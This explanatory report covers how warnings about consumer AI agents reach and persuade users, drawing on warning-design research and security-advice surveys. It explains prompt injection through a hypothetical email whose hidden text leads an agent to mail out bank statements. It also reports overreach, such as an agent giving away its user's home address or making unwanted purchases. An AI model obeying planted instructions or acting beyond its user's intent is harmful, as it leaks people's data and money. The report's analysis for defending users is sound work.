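# How safety warnings about AI agents reach and persuade ordinary users

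## What AI agents can do to their users, and how a warning reaches someone

An AI agent is an AI system that can carry out tasks with tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a payment card, as well as answer questions. A chatbot can draft an email for its user to copy and send. In the Associated Press article *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, Ortutay (2026) explained that an agent can in theory handle the whole exchange: it receives a colleague's message, works out what the user might want to say and sends the answer. To do this, the agent needs access to the user's accounts, which creates the risk that a stranger hijacks it or that it does more than its user wanted. A warning is any message that tells a user about such a risk, from an on-screen notice to a news story.

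### Consumer agents in late 2026

Until 2026, agents were mainly a tool for programmers. Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* (2026) describes Muse, which Meta released in the United States on September 8, as one of the first mass-market agents from a major technology company. Earlier agents such as OpenClaw were popular with developers but had not caught on widely.

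Several kinds of AI agent were on sale by the end of the year. A browser agent works inside a web browser. The one in OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, for instance, can research a holiday or complete a purchase, and it can use sites where the user is logged in if the user allows it. A desktop agent can also operate other programs on the computer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, which is aimed at workplaces, describes a model that works across websites, desktop applications and a company's internal tools.

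Personal assistants go further, because they keep working unattended. Muse runs on its own computer in Meta's cloud, and people message it in an app or through WhatsApp. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it can send email, book travel, fill in forms and negotiate on the user's behalf, and it continues after the user closes the app. Meta says it requires "no technical experience". OpenAI followed on September 29 with Dots. Each Dot also runs on its own cloud computer, with a browser, and users can link it to any of over 4,000 apps. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, described a demonstration in which a Dot detected that its user was working through dinner, checked the calendar, suggested two deliveries with prices and held the chosen order until the user approved it. Muse is free for most uses and topped the download charts in its early days,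 while OpenAI aimed Dots first at high-end subscribers, as Fried (2026) reported in *Meet OpenAI's "dots"*.

Both companies rely on approval prompts, which are requests for the user to allow or refuse one action by the agent. Meta says Muse shows one before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase.

### The main risks

Prompt injection is an attack in which instructions hidden in a web page, email or file make an agent do something its user did not ask for. It works because the model behind the agent reads the user's request and the outside material together, and may follow instructions from either. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a user who asks an agent to research apartments and gets a poor recommendation because an attacker planted text in a listing.

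Early versions of these attacks were blunt orders, placed for example in an edited Wikipedia article, but newer ones resemble the letters that con artists write to people. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a 2025 email that opens with pleasantries about a restructuring project, then claims that the recipient's "assistant tool" has "full authorization" to collect an employee's details and submit them to an outside system. In testing, the email worked 50% of the time when the user had asked ChatGPT to do deep research on the day's emails. This figure comes from one attack and one request, so it isn't a success rate for everyday use. As of November 2025, OpenAI had not yet seen attackers adopt the technique on a significant scale.

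Overreach is an agent doing more than its user authorised, with no attacker involved. Muse did this when it agreed a sale on Facebook Marketplace and gave the buyer its user's home address without the user's knowledge (Grantham-Philips, *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, 2026). Agent companies know about this problem. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the model that powers Dots, its research vice-president Amelia Glaese said staff had taken care to teach the model "to stay in bounds of what the user intended" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). This is difficult because people seldom spell out all their bounds.

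Either cause can lead to leaked personal data. Veronica Rivera, a security researcher at Georgia Tech, told Grantham-Philips that using an agent is like handing someone "your keys and a to-do list", and that both the help and the risk depend on which keys. Access to a mailbox or calendar can also put friends, family and colleagues at risk, because it contains their details.

Unwanted purchases can also happen with or without an attacker. A planted instruction can steer an agent to the wrong product, or the agent can mistakenly buy something its user only wanted priced. Payment safeguards help only in part. Muse can pay with a one-time card number, which hides the real card from the shop but doesn't stop an unwanted purchase. The user has to rely on the approval prompt to prevent the purchase, or on the right to return the goods afterwards.

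### An invented example: the mailbox

Suppose a woman called Dana uses an agent to sort her mail. This example follows the pattern of those OpenAI has published.

1. Dana connects the agent to her mailbox and lets it read and send. At eight in the morning she types: "Answer whatever came in overnight and file the rest."
2. The agent opens 23 messages. Their text enters the model alongside Dana's request, and the model has to separate her instructions from everyone else's words.
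3. One message looks like a routine note from a mortgage broker. Below the signature, in white letters on a white background, an attacker has written that assistants handling this mailbox have permission to complete the file, and should reply with the two latest bank statements.
4. The agent treats the paragraph as part of the job. It searches the mailbox, finds the statements and attaches them to a polite reply.
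5. An approval prompt appears on Dana's phone, listing nine replies ready to go. She is on a train, the first three look fine, and she allows them all.
6. The agent reports that it has answered nine messages and filed 14. The report is accurate. Dana has never seen the broker's email, and nothing on her screen suggests that anything went wrong.

The attack could have failed at step 4. OpenAI reports that in most of the cases it knows of, the agent refuses because of its safety training. For the rest, the company has built a check that detects when information from the conversation is about to go to a third party, and then either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. Its engineers say an attack needs a "source", which is a way to influence the agent, and a "sink", which is an action that does damage in the wrong context. Here the sink was sending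 email, which Dana had allowed. With read-only permission, the agent would still have read the planted paragraph, but it could not have emailed the statements.

The agent can also overreach in the same mailbox without a broker being involved. It might accept a wedding invitation or promise a client a discount because the instruction to "answer whatever came in" seemed to cover it.

### The forms a warning takes

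Some warnings would have reached Dana before she connected anything. One kind is the launch notice, the announcement or first screen with which a company introduces its product. Meta's announcement of Muse, for example, says that people choose which apps to connect and whether the agent may only read their mail or also send it. It emphasizes protections, and readers have to infer the dangers from them. A help page gives more detail to people who look for it. OpenAI's 2025 page on prompt injection explains the attack and advises users to limit an agent's access, give it specific instructions and check carefully before confirming an action.

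Other warnings come from outside the company. An official advisory is a notice from a government agency or regulator, and nonprofit groups publish advice in much the same style. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta's Muse AI surprises users* cautions that agents with access to a lot of personal data may behave unexpectedly, and Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy and security?* examines OpenAI's early claim that "you're always in control". News stories reach people who were not looking for advice. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* the cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz says he does not trust the commercial agents with his email or bank details, because they could be "taken advantage of" or go beyond what their users tell them to do. Warnings also spread by word of mouth, which now includes social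 media. The man whose address Muse gave away told the story in widely shared posts before the Associated Press article appeared.

Unlike all these other warnings, the approval prompt arrives during the task. It is also an active warning, which stops the task until the user responds. Launch notices, help pages, advisories and news stories are passive warnings, which people can ignore without doing anything. Cranor, in *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, a 2008 paper on computer security, treats passive and active warnings as two ends of a scale. A change in an icon's colour is near the passive end, and her example of the active end is the Firefox browser's refusal to load a suspected fraud site unless the user clicks to override it.

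Active warnings can be overused. Cranor points out that frequent interruptions over minor hazards can lead people to ignore similar warnings about severe ones. This decline in attention to a repeated warning is called habituation, and an agent that sends dozens of emails a day could easily cause it if each email triggered a warning.

### From source to behaviour

Researchers who study labels on chemicals, medicines and machinery widely use the communication-human information processing model, or C-HIP, to work out why a particular warning fails. The psychologist Michael Wogalter and his colleagues introduced it in 1999, and *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) sets it out alongside the evidence on good design. In this model, a warning starts from a source and travels through a channel to a person. It must then pass through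 several stages within that person: attention, comprehension, beliefs and attitudes, motivation, and finally behaviour.

The source is whoever issues the warning, and it affects how hazardous and how believable people find the message. The channel is the means of delivery, such as a screen, a newspaper or a friend. *A Communication--Human Information Processing (C--HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace* (Conzola and Wogalter, 2001) describes two parts of attention, which are turning to the warning and then staying with it long enough to take in the information. Warnings work best close to the hazard in time and space. In one experiment that Wogalter and colleagues cite, 98% of participants noticed a warning on the filing cabinet they were using.

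Whether users understand a warning depends on its content and wording. Wogalter and colleagues recommend four components: a signal word, the hazard, the consequences and an instruction for avoiding them. For Dana, that might read: "Warning: emails can contain hidden instructions to your agent. It could send your bank statements to a stranger. Open every attachment before you allow a reply." A notice that her agent "may be vulnerable to prompt injection" describes the hazard with a term she has probably never seen and omits the other three components.

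Someone who understands a warning may still not believe that it applies to them. People tend to see less danger in a product they know well, whereas those who have been injured, or know someone who has, report that they intend to take more care. Motivation depends on the time and effort that complying takes, so Dana may accept that the risk is real and still prefer to finish before her stop. Even if she decides to comply, she may fail at the last stage because she cannot find the setting that turns off sending. Cranor added the user's capabilities to her own version of the model for this reason. She also added interference, because in computer security an attacker may obscure or imitate the warning.

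Losses at successive stages multiply. The figures below are invented, for a warning meant for 10,000 users.

| Stage | Share of those remaining who pass | People left |
|---|---:|---:|
| See the warning | 60% | 6,000 |
| Read it | 50% | 3,000 |
| Understand it | 50% | 1,500 |
| Believe it | 50% | 750 |
| Act on it | 40% | 300 |

Multiplying the five stages gives 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.03, so 3% of the audience acts, even though no stage loses more than 60% of the people who reach it. Showing the warning to everybody would raise the result only to 5%. Doubling the share who act at the last stage, from 40% to 80%, would raise it to 6%. If 80% of people passed each stage, about a third of the audience would act.

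The same calculation helps in interpreting experiments on adherence, the share of people shown a warning who do what it advises. A laboratory study that ensures every participant sees the warning skips the first row of the table, so it would record 5% when the figure outside the laboratory would be 3%.

Multiplying the percentages works only if each one is a share of the people who passed the previous stage. Improving one stage may also change the results of others, since a louder notice may draw in people who care less and drop out later. Cranor cautions that people skip or repeat steps. For example, Dana could refuse a prompt because the word "bank" made her nervous, without understanding anything about hidden instructions.

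### Why agents are harder to warn about than phishing

Phishing, in which a fraudulent message tricks a person into giving away a password or other sensitive information, is the familiar threat closest to prompt injection, and OpenAI uses the comparison to explain prompt injection. The comparison conveys what the attack is well, but it is less helpful for explaining what to do. A phishing victim at least reads the message, so a warning can appear beside the suspect link, and the advice not to click is easy to follow.

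Dana never opens the broker's email. Advice to look out for suspicious messages wouldn't help her, because she uses an agent so that she doesn't have to read them. OpenAI advises users to avoid broad instructions such as the one she gave, and to watch the agent while it works on sensitive sites such as a bank's, which it compares to keeping your hands on the wheel of a self-driving car. This advice is sensible, but following it means giving up part of what users wanted from the product, so the motivation stage is harder than it is for phishing.

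The user may also not notice the harm. Muse keeps a full record of its actions and Dots have an activity view, but these help only if somebody opens them. A leaked bank statement is still in the mailbox the next morning, so nothing looks missing. If bad experiences make people careful, a user who never learns of the leak doesn't learn to be careful from it, and the agent becomes more familiar with each day that seems uneventful. Overreach is even harder to describe in advance, because it involves no suspicious message or sender that a warning could teach people to spot.

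Agents do have the advantage that they can pause to warn the user immediately before a harmful act. Dana's prompt appeared at that point, but it gave her too little information because it listed replies for her to approve without showing the hidden paragraph that had produced one of them. Cranor notes that warnings specialists regard a warning as a last resort for hazards that designers cannot remove. If Dana's agent had been unable to send attachments to strangers, she would not have needed a warning about the broker.

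## Where people get security advice and whom they trust

The C-HIP model begins with a source because people believe some messengers more readily than others. Consumer agents are so new that most evidence about messengers concerns older subjects, such as passwords and antivirus software, though a few recent studies cover chatbots and AI in general.

### Where people learn security habits

For *How I Learned to be Secure*, Redmiles, Kross and Mazurek surveyed 526 US internet users in April 2016, using quotas to match the census on age, race, income and gender. They asked about four habits that security experts recommend: using strong passwords, running antivirus software, installing updates and turning on two-factor authentication, which adds a second check to a password, such as a code sent by text message. For each habit they practised, respondents said how they had learned it or why they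 had started.

Most respondents had learned something from the software itself. Four in five credited a prompt, such as a password meter or an update reminder, for at least one habit, and 53% had picked one up because a device or service did it automatically or required it. For advice beyond this, people relied mostly on the media and on family and friends. About 42% named family or friends, 33% a service provider such as a bank or an internet company, 30% their workplace, 28% a bad experience (their own or somebody else's) and 18% school. About 60% of the advice from family and friends came from someone with a background in computing. Advertisements and fictional stories each accounted for a quarter of the advice from the media.

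A requirement can change what people do without doing much to persuade them. Of the 236 respondents who used two-factor authentication on some services but not others, 62% did so because those services required it. Of the 149 who never used it, 64% had never seen any information about it or received an invitation to turn it on. For them, communication failed at the very start of the C-HIP model, before trust could matter. An AI agent company can reach such people by putting a choice on the setup screen, which every user goes through, whereas a help page reaches only those who look for it.

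Advice was also unevenly spread. Redmiles and colleagues scored respondents' web skills from 1 to 5, and each extra point was associated with 41% higher odds of having learned security advice from a workplace and 32% higher odds of having learned it from the media. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 60% chance means odds of 1.5.) The odds of citing work were almost three times as high for people with incomes above $100,000 as for people with incomes below $50,000. They were 4.5 times as high for people who handled sensitive data, such as medical records, as for people who did not.

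In the regression results of Redmiles and colleagues, more skilled users had higher odds of taking advice from a service provider, and the link between skill and advice from family or friends was weak enough to be due to chance. These results don't support their conclusion that less skilled users rely more on all three sources. The finding about work is better supported, and it matters for agents such as Muse, which people use at home. Someone who has retired, or whose job involves no confidential data, is less likely to have an IT department that will tell them about prompt injection.

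### Advice and reported incidents

If some sources give better security advice than others, people who use them might suffer fewer incidents. *Where is the Digital Divide?*, by Redmiles, Kross and Mazurek, analyses a telephone survey of 3,000 people across the United States, conducted for the research institute Data & Society in late 2015. Sources of advice differed clearly by education. Among people with at least a bachelor's degree, 26% had asked a co-worker and 21% had used a non-government website, compared with 15% and 11% of people without a degree. A little under half of each group took advice from friends.

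Respondents also said whether they had experienced five problems: stolen personal information, a compromised account, a scam, a job or other opportunity lost over something online, or a post about them that they had not agreed to. About 49% had experienced at least one. The odds of reporting a problem were 85% higher among people who took advice from friends than among those who didn't, and 92% higher among people who took advice from websites. These links held when the researchers took education and income into account. Looking at education alone, graduates were unexpectedly slightly more likely to report a problem than everyone else (53% against 47%).

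The paper's second set of figures is harder to accept. According to these figures, 49% of people advised by friends reported a problem, compared with 25% of those advised by co-workers, 21% by non-government websites, 14% by government websites and 8% by teachers or librarians. Redmiles (2017), in *Can better advice keep you safer online?*, repeated these rates for a general audience and recommended librarians as an underused source. But if 49% of everyone had a problem, and website users had higher odds of one than other people, their rate should be above 49%, not 21%.

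Most likely, the percentages are the wrong way round, and 49% is the share of people with a problem who had consulted friends. That would fit the figures for the whole population in Redmiles's article, where 38% of Americans had help from people close to them and 20% from co-workers. If so, the 8% for librarians and teachers means only that few people ask them and isn't evidence that their advice is good.

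Even if the percentages were correct, they would not show that better sources make people safer. The interviewers asked whether respondents had *ever* used a source and *ever* had a problem, so nobody can tell which came first. A man who loses money to a scam and then asks his brother for help is counted as someone who takes advice from family and has had an incident, though the advice did not cause the loss. People with many online accounts also have more to lose and more reason to ask for advice, so advice and incidents would be linked even if the advice had no effect.

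Some incidents also go unnoticed. Dana, who doesn't know that her agent sent her bank statements to a stranger, would tell an interviewer that nothing had happened to her. A user with a technically minded colleague might discover the same leak and report it, which would make the colleague look like a bad source of advice. Redmiles and colleagues warn against drawing causal conclusions and suggest that bad advice and late advice both play a part. The popular article makes stronger claims. It says that people often get advice before an incident, which the survey could not establish, and that better sources will keep more people safe.

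### Judging the messenger

In *I Think They're Trying to Tell Me Something*, Redmiles, Malone and Mazurek studied why people accept security advice from some sources and ignore others. In 2015 they interviewed 25 people in a large US metropolitan area for about an hour each. They asked about both digital security and physical security, such as locking doors and walking alone, to compare the two.

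Eleven of the 25 participants accepted or rejected digital security advice based on how much they trusted whoever gave it. For physical security advice, only three mentioned the source, while seven relied on their own sense of whether the advice was plausible. One woman explained that she knows to worry when somebody walks up with a gun, but computer security protects her from threats she knows nothing about.

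Without that knowledge, people used shortcuts to judge advice in the media. Some looked at the author or the outlet, and others at users' comments. One man trusted news that had appeared in several places because "if it's not good, multiple places won't pick it up", though this test works badly when every outlet has copied the same press release. Some preferred tips that were easy to follow. One woman found advice more credible because it was the opposite of what she was doing.

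This result needs cautious interpretation because 15 of the 25 participants worked with confidential data or held a security clearance. Nine of those 15 judged advice by its source, compared with two of the other ten. Employers train people in sensitive jobs to be suspicious of unknown senders, and these participants may have applied the same habit at home.

In the 526-person survey, people's reasons for taking advice varied by subject. Trust in the source was the most common reason for antivirus software (53%) and updates (51%). For passwords (57%), two-factor authentication (52%) and locking doors (58%), more people said that the information had made sense to them than that they trusted the source. Redmiles and colleagues suggest that people have heard enough about passwords to assess such advice for themselves.

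Users can probably judge some warnings about agents for themselves but must take others on trust. Prompt injection attacks are invisible, like the threats antivirus software guards against, and few users could say whether a proposed defence would work, so they will have to take somebody's word for it. Overreach is easier to judge. Anyone who has left a house key with a neighbour can see what is wrong with an assistant that gives out its user's address, without needing an expert to confirm it.

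When people do judge advice by its source, they look for a motive. The most common reason survey respondents gave for rejecting antivirus advice, at 33%, was "They were trying to sell me something." Eight of the 25 interviewees had also rejected security advice because it looked like marketing. Users may reject warnings about agents for the same reason, since the companies that know the most detail about the risks also sell agents or protection against those risks.

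An experiment gives stronger evidence that the messenger matters. In *Who Provides Phishing Training?*, Wash and Cooper sent four fake phishing emails to about 2,000 randomly chosen staff at a large US university in late 2016. The first time people clicked a link, they landed on a training page. Some pages gave facts and advice, while others told a story about a phishing incident, and each kind came either from a security expert or from an ordinary person like the reader. Wash and Cooper assigned the versions at random, gave a fifth group no training, and counted who clicked links in later emails over the next six weeks.

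Facts and advice worked better than no training, but only when they came from the expert. Stories worked slightly less well than facts overall, but they were much more effective from a peer than from an expert. Wash and Cooper assigned the pages at random, so the difference cannot come from cautious people seeking out better sources, as it could in the telephone survey. The groups were smaller than planned because only people who clicked saw a training page, and just 11.7% of staff clicked before training, compared with the expected 30%.

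For agent warnings, this favours having security researchers explain how a hidden instruction works and which permission to switch off, while users who lost something describe what happened. A company that presents its advice as a chatty anecdote may get the benefit of neither expertise nor first-hand experience.

### What stories, news and web pages teach

People hear anecdotes about security whether or not anyone designs them. For *Stories as Informal Lessons About Security* (2012), Rader, Wash and Brooks surveyed 301 students at a US university about security stories they had heard from others. Most had learned a lesson from a story told by family or friends, and many had passed the story on, so a single incident could influence people who had never met the victim.

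Students are not typical computer users, so Pfeffer, Mai and colleagues (*Replication*, 2022) repeated the survey with 299 people of more varied ages and education, and confirmed many of the original findings. Younger and more educated people were less likely to be moved by a story or to change their thinking because of it, which suggests that the student sample had, if anything, understated the effect of stories.

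Stories about security problems don't always change behaviour. The 25 interviewees described 45 bad experiences, some their own and some second-hand. They changed a digital habit after 20 of these, a physical habit after 14, and nothing after 11. Fiction and television could work as well as real life. One man put a password on his home Wi-Fi after seeing a programme in which people went from house to house looking for open networks. Listeners did nothing if they thought the victim had already taken every sensible precaution, or if they couldn't tell what had gone wrong. They also dismissed stories about people they considered less competent than themselves. Two participants changed nothing after friends caught computer viruses, because they blamed the friends' lack of expertise.

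The man whose home address Muse gave to a buyer told a story that passes some of these tests, because the harm is obvious and the cause is clear enough. Whether listeners change their settings may depend on whether they see him as an ordinary customer or as someone who should have known better.

Stories also differ from other sources in the information they contain. Rader and Wash, in *Identifying Patterns in Informal Sources of Security Information*, compared the students' 301 stories with 1,072 articles from 16 newspapers and 509 advice pages from government agencies, universities and companies, nearly all from 2011 and 2012. They sorted the material into ten topics using a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. For each source, the table shows the share of documents in which each topic was the most or second most prominent.

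| Topic | Stories | News articles | Advice pages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hackers and being hacked | 58% | 22% | 2% |
| Data breaches | 12% | 37% | 5% |
| National cybersecurity | 4% | 36% | 4% |
| Passwords and encryption | 9% | 11% | 33% |
| Credit cards and identity theft | 22% | 14% | 25% |
| Privacy and online safety | 12% | 13% | 11% |

People telling stories focused mostly on who was behind an attack. Newspapers focused on large events and their consequences, and advice pages on how attacks work and what to do about them. Phishing and spam featured prominently in 55% of the advice pages but only about 15% of the news articles, presumably because everyday threats aren't newsworthy. Someone who learned only from friends would know to fear hackers, but might not connect that fear with choosing a better password. Of the advice pages, 26% discussed viruses together with passwords and encryption,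 compared with only 6% of the stories.

This record shows what people could have read or heard, but not what they took away from it. The topic model relies on word frequencies, so it also doesn't measure tone or accuracy. The year matters too, because newspapers heavily covered a huge breach of Sony's PlayStation network in 2011.

Still, the pattern suggests that overreach is especially hard to warn people about, because there is no hacker to talk about. A friend who retells the Marketplace incident may add one, because security stories usually have one, and the listener will then worry about strangers breaking in instead of learning to limit what the agent may do on its own. Advice pages, by contrast, explain the mechanism and list the precautions but seldom describe someone it happened to.

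### How people judge AI products

For *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI*, Cao, Dong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 users of AI tools in the United States between August and October 2025. Twenty of them also sketched the security information they would like to see. The researchers advertised a study of experiences with AI, without mentioning security or privacy, so that participants would be less inclined to give the answers they thought were expected. Eighteen of the 21 used their favourite tool at least once a day, and for 13 that tool was ChatGPT.

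Security information rarely decided which tool the 21 people adopted. Fourteen said a tool's popularity had influenced them, 12 cited whether it suited their needs and seven cited price. Seven said without prompting that security or privacy had mattered to them, but ten said the information they needed was not available or usable when they were choosing.

So they guessed, and ten of the 14 who cited popularity took it as a sign that the tool protected its users well. One man felt fairly safe with ChatGPT because he thought anything that went wrong for him would also go wrong for all its many other users. This is partly reasonable, since a widely used product attracts journalists and security researchers, and its maker has a reputation to lose. The argument is weaker for agents, because a prompt injection can hit one mailbox and leave no trace that anyone else would notice. A popular agent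 is also a more rewarding target, since an attacker can reuse the same hidden text against millions of users. Muse's place at the top of the download charts would have reassured these participants, but they would have learned nothing from it about Muse's defences.

After adoption, 15 of the 21 people consulted official documents such as privacy policies, but 13 of them skimmed the documents and the other two asked an AI tool for a summary. Six complained that long and difficult texts left them unsure what they had agreed to. One woman said that a policy had made her feel "a little bit better", although she had quickly become bored and hadn't understood all of it. The mere existence of the document reassured her, which is the opposite of what a warning should do.

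But eight of the 21 doubted that the official information was credible. One had read the security claims in the terms of service and still did not know whether to believe them. Another had gone through the privacy settings in ChatGPT and Copilot without much faith that they worked as promised. A third pointed out that when he told ChatGPT not to remember a session, he could not check whether it had followed the instruction.

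The same doubt applies more strongly to agents. A user who forbids an agent to send email can at least check the sent folder, but it is much harder to verify a company's promise that it screens web pages for hidden instructions.

Only six participants had turned to outside sources. All six used online communities such as Reddit, and three also read articles. These sources strongly influenced some of them. One man decided not to use the chatbot Grok after reading about how it handled personal information. A woman who learned that other people's ChatGPT conversations had turned up in Google searches used it less, stopped logging in and asked only generic questions. She had compared official documents with users' accounts of "how those things have played out", and because of the incident she came to distrust other companies' privacy policies too.

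Four of the 21 participants asked for independent evaluations or audits when they described what they would believe. One man imagined a website that would check every company's practices and let consumers compare them. Another wanted both government involvement and accredited private assessors, as with certified organic food, because he thought each could offset the other's weaknesses. Four is a small number, and the interviewers never tested whether a seal of approval would change anyone's choice. People would also need a reason to trust the seal. If they read popularity as protection, they may read a badge the same way and never ask what the auditor examined.

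Cao and colleagues studied AI tools in general, and their participants worried mainly about who could see their data. None of the findings is specific to agents that act on a user's behalf. The study received a Google research gift, one of its six authors is a Google employee, and five participants named Google's Gemini as their most-used tool. The paper criticizes the industry as a whole, so there is no obvious sign that the funding softened it.

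### Whom people trust about AI safety

*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll by Bryson Gillette, asked 2,000 US adults in autumn 2025 where they got information about AI and whom they most trusted for guidance on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, published the poll. Respondents most trusted university AI researchers and international bodies, followed by AI researchers at nonprofits and independent technology journalists, while one in five trusted nobody for this guidance.

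Respondents' answers varied with how much they knew about AI. Bryson Gillette asked them what AI systems can already do and grouped them into three levels by how many questions they answered correctly.

| Knowledge of AI's abilities | Share of sample | Main information sources | Most trusted on AI safety |
|---|---:|---|---|
| High | 24% | Science communicators, traditional news | University researchers |
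| Moderate | 61% | Social media, traditional news | University researchers, international bodies |
| Low | 15% | Social media, traditional news | University researchers, nonprofit researchers and AI company staff, equally |

Low scorers trusted AI companies' executives and engineers as much as academics. They are also the least able to notice if a company plays down a risk. However, the correct answers included that AI can already deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down, so a high score partly reflects having heard safety warnings before. It is therefore unsurprising that high scorers were more worried.

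Distrust was highest among the people who might most need a warning. Of those who had never used AI, 35% trusted nobody for guidance, as did 31% of those who said they knew nothing about it. Among people who were very concerned about AI's long-term effects, 30% trusted nobody, so worry evidently doesn't make people more willing to listen.

The Future of Life Institute, which sponsored the poll, is a nonprofit that issues warnings about AI, so a finding that people trust nonprofit researchers and want heavy regulation helps its case. The poll's wording matters more here, because respondents read about AI systems that match or far exceed human experts and answered questions about risks such as mass unemployment and human extinction. People may want an academic's opinion on those risks and still ask a relative whether it's safe to connect an AI agent to their email.

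Government agencies also issue warnings, but fewer Americans now trust federal information on several topics. The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, polled 1,036 US adults in July and August 2026. According to its *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), the share with a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal information about health care fell from 26% in 2024 to 16%. Over the same period, the share fell from 26% to 18% for inflation and the cost of living, from 25% to 15% for jobs, and from 22% to 13% for elections and politics.

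The decline AP-NORC found covered such different subjects that it would probably affect official warnings about agents at least somewhat. However, AP-NORC did not ask about AI safety or cybersecurity, and an advisory about hidden instructions in emails is less political than an inflation figure. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, people still wanted national regulators to help decide how advanced AI develops. The two results are compatible, since someone can want a regulator to have power over companies without believing what the current government publishes.

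People trust AI no more than these other sources. Only 9% of AP-NORC's respondents were extremely or very confident that information from AI is reliable and factual, and 49% had little or no confidence in it. This matters because some users already ask chatbots to explain security documents, and an agent's own approval prompt is, in a sense, information from AI.

### The sources people trust and the sources they meet

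University researchers were the most trusted guides in the Future of Life Institute's poll, but people got their information about AI mainly from social media, traditional news and science communicators. Researchers' warnings therefore usually reach people second-hand. For example, Veronica Rivera's comparison of an agent to someone holding your keys reached the public because an Associated Press journalist quoted her. If newspapers still choose stories as they did in 2011, readers will hear about dramatic breaches more often than about which permission to turn off.

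Agent companies, by contrast, reach every user through their own screens, and more people in the 2016 survey had learned security habits from prompts than from any other source. Yet more than a third of Cao and colleagues' participants doubted what AI companies say about security, and people reject advice when they suspect a sales pitch. Government advice currently has neither wide reach nor wide trust. About one in ten people in the 2015 telephone survey had used a government website for security advice, and that was well before the recent fall in trust.

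Friends and relatives come closest to combining trust with reach, particularly those who work in computing and advise everybody else. A researcher or consumer group trying to reach Dana might do better to give her brother-in-law in IT something short and accurate to pass on than to write to her directly. The surveys don't show whether this would work, because the friends who gave security advice in 2016 were talking about familiar products, and someone who maintains office networks may know very little about agents.

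People also don't always describe their own behaviour accurately. In the 526-person survey, 84% said they used antivirus software, close to the 88% of computers on which an industry analysis found it. The match was poor for updates. About 37% of respondents said they installed all updates immediately and another 41% soon afterwards, but an analysis of computer logs found that users had patched at most 14% of vulnerabilities by the time an exploit appeared. Redmiles and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures are not identical, because one counts people and the other counts machines, and because respondents interpret "immediately" differently. Some people may also have given the answer they thought they should.

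Answers about trust are even harder to check, because there is no log to compare them with. Respondents can name only the sources they noticed and remember, and they may credit a habit to a news article when a colleague's remark had already partly convinced them. They also answer in general terms. Someone who says she trusts university researchers may not give up a convenient feature on a researcher's advice when she is busy and in a hurry.

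## Why most security advice goes unfollowed

People can trust the source of security advice, understand the advice and still not follow it. Researchers have suggested three explanations other than the laziness or ignorance that security specialists have often blamed: the advice takes more time than it saves, people have limited effort to give to security, or the advice alarms them without offering a remedy they can use. All three could be true of the same person, but each suggests a different way to warn users of AI agents.

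### The price of following advice

Users who reject security advice are often making a sensible economic choice, according to Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*. Everyone who follows the advice pays for it in time, usually every day, but the only people who gain are the few who would otherwise have become victims. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, proposed that a piece of advice does more good than harm only if

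cost of following it < Δp × H

Here Δp is the amount by which the advice lowers a user's yearly chance of becoming a victim, and H is the harm to each victim. He complained that advice-givers usually check only that the advice reduces risk at all, which ignores the value of users' time.

One of his examples is the advice to inspect web addresses for signs of phishing. It began as a few simple tips, but attackers adapted, and by 2009 users needed to know, for instance, that a familiar company name at the start of an address proves nothing about who owns the site. He worked out how much time this was worth:

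1. He and a colleague had earlier estimated that phishing cost Americans $60 million a year.
2. Divided among 180 million adults online, that is 33 cents each.
3. At the minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, 33 cents pays for about 2.8 minutes. (The paper gives 2.6, a small slip.)

Advice that takes longer than this each year costs more than it could save, even if it stops every phishing attack. The calculation also assumes that users bear the whole loss, but banks refunded most of it. US rules limited a customer's liability for an unauthorised transfer to $50 if the customer reported it within two days of discovering it.

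Phishing victims lose time as well as money. Herley took an estimate that phishing caught 0.37% of users a year and assumed that each victim spent ten hours sorting it out, which averages 2.2 minutes per user per year. Reading web addresses for one minute a day takes 365 minutes a year, or 164 times as long. He also calculated that advice that halves the risk should take no more than 0.36 seconds a day, but he did not apply the halving. The limit should be 0.18 seconds.

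A fairer comparison would count the money lost to phishing as well as the time, which brings the total to about five minutes a year. A minute a day is still more than 70 times that, so the estimates would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion.

The argument is less convincing as an account of how users think. Herley treats ignoring advice as a sign that people have weighed it up and decided it is not worth the effort. But he also points out that even experts don't know how often most attacks succeed, so ordinary users can hardly have done the calculation. They may have skipped a precaution before and noticed no ill effects. Demjaha, Parkin and Pym, in *The boundedly rational employee*, criticise workplace security programmes for assuming that staff are fully rational, and propose a framework for people with a limited capacity to make decisions.

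### What average losses leave out

The main reply to this argument is that an average doesn't show how losses are distributed among users. If the $60 million came from the 0.37% of users who fell for phishing, the average victim lost about $90. Most people wouldn't give up a minute a day to avoid a small chance of losing $90, but they might do much more to protect their life savings.

Suppose a household has $5,000 in savings and a 1% chance each year of losing $4,000 of it. The average loss is $40 a year. Economists often assume that losing half your wealth hurts equally whether you are rich or poor, and on that assumption the household should be willing to pay about $80 a year to remove the risk. If only $400 were at stake, the average loss would be $4 and the household should be willing to pay about $4.17. Large losses therefore warrant more precaution than their average suggests, but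 in this example only about twice as much, which is not enough to justify advice that costs 70 times what it saves.

Herley argued that security experts dwell on the worst case, whereas users respond to what usually happens. For phishing, he put the harm to a victim at 270 times the average harm across all users, so an expert who describes only the victim's experience will oversell the advice. Still, someone who could not recover from the worst case has good reason to think about it.

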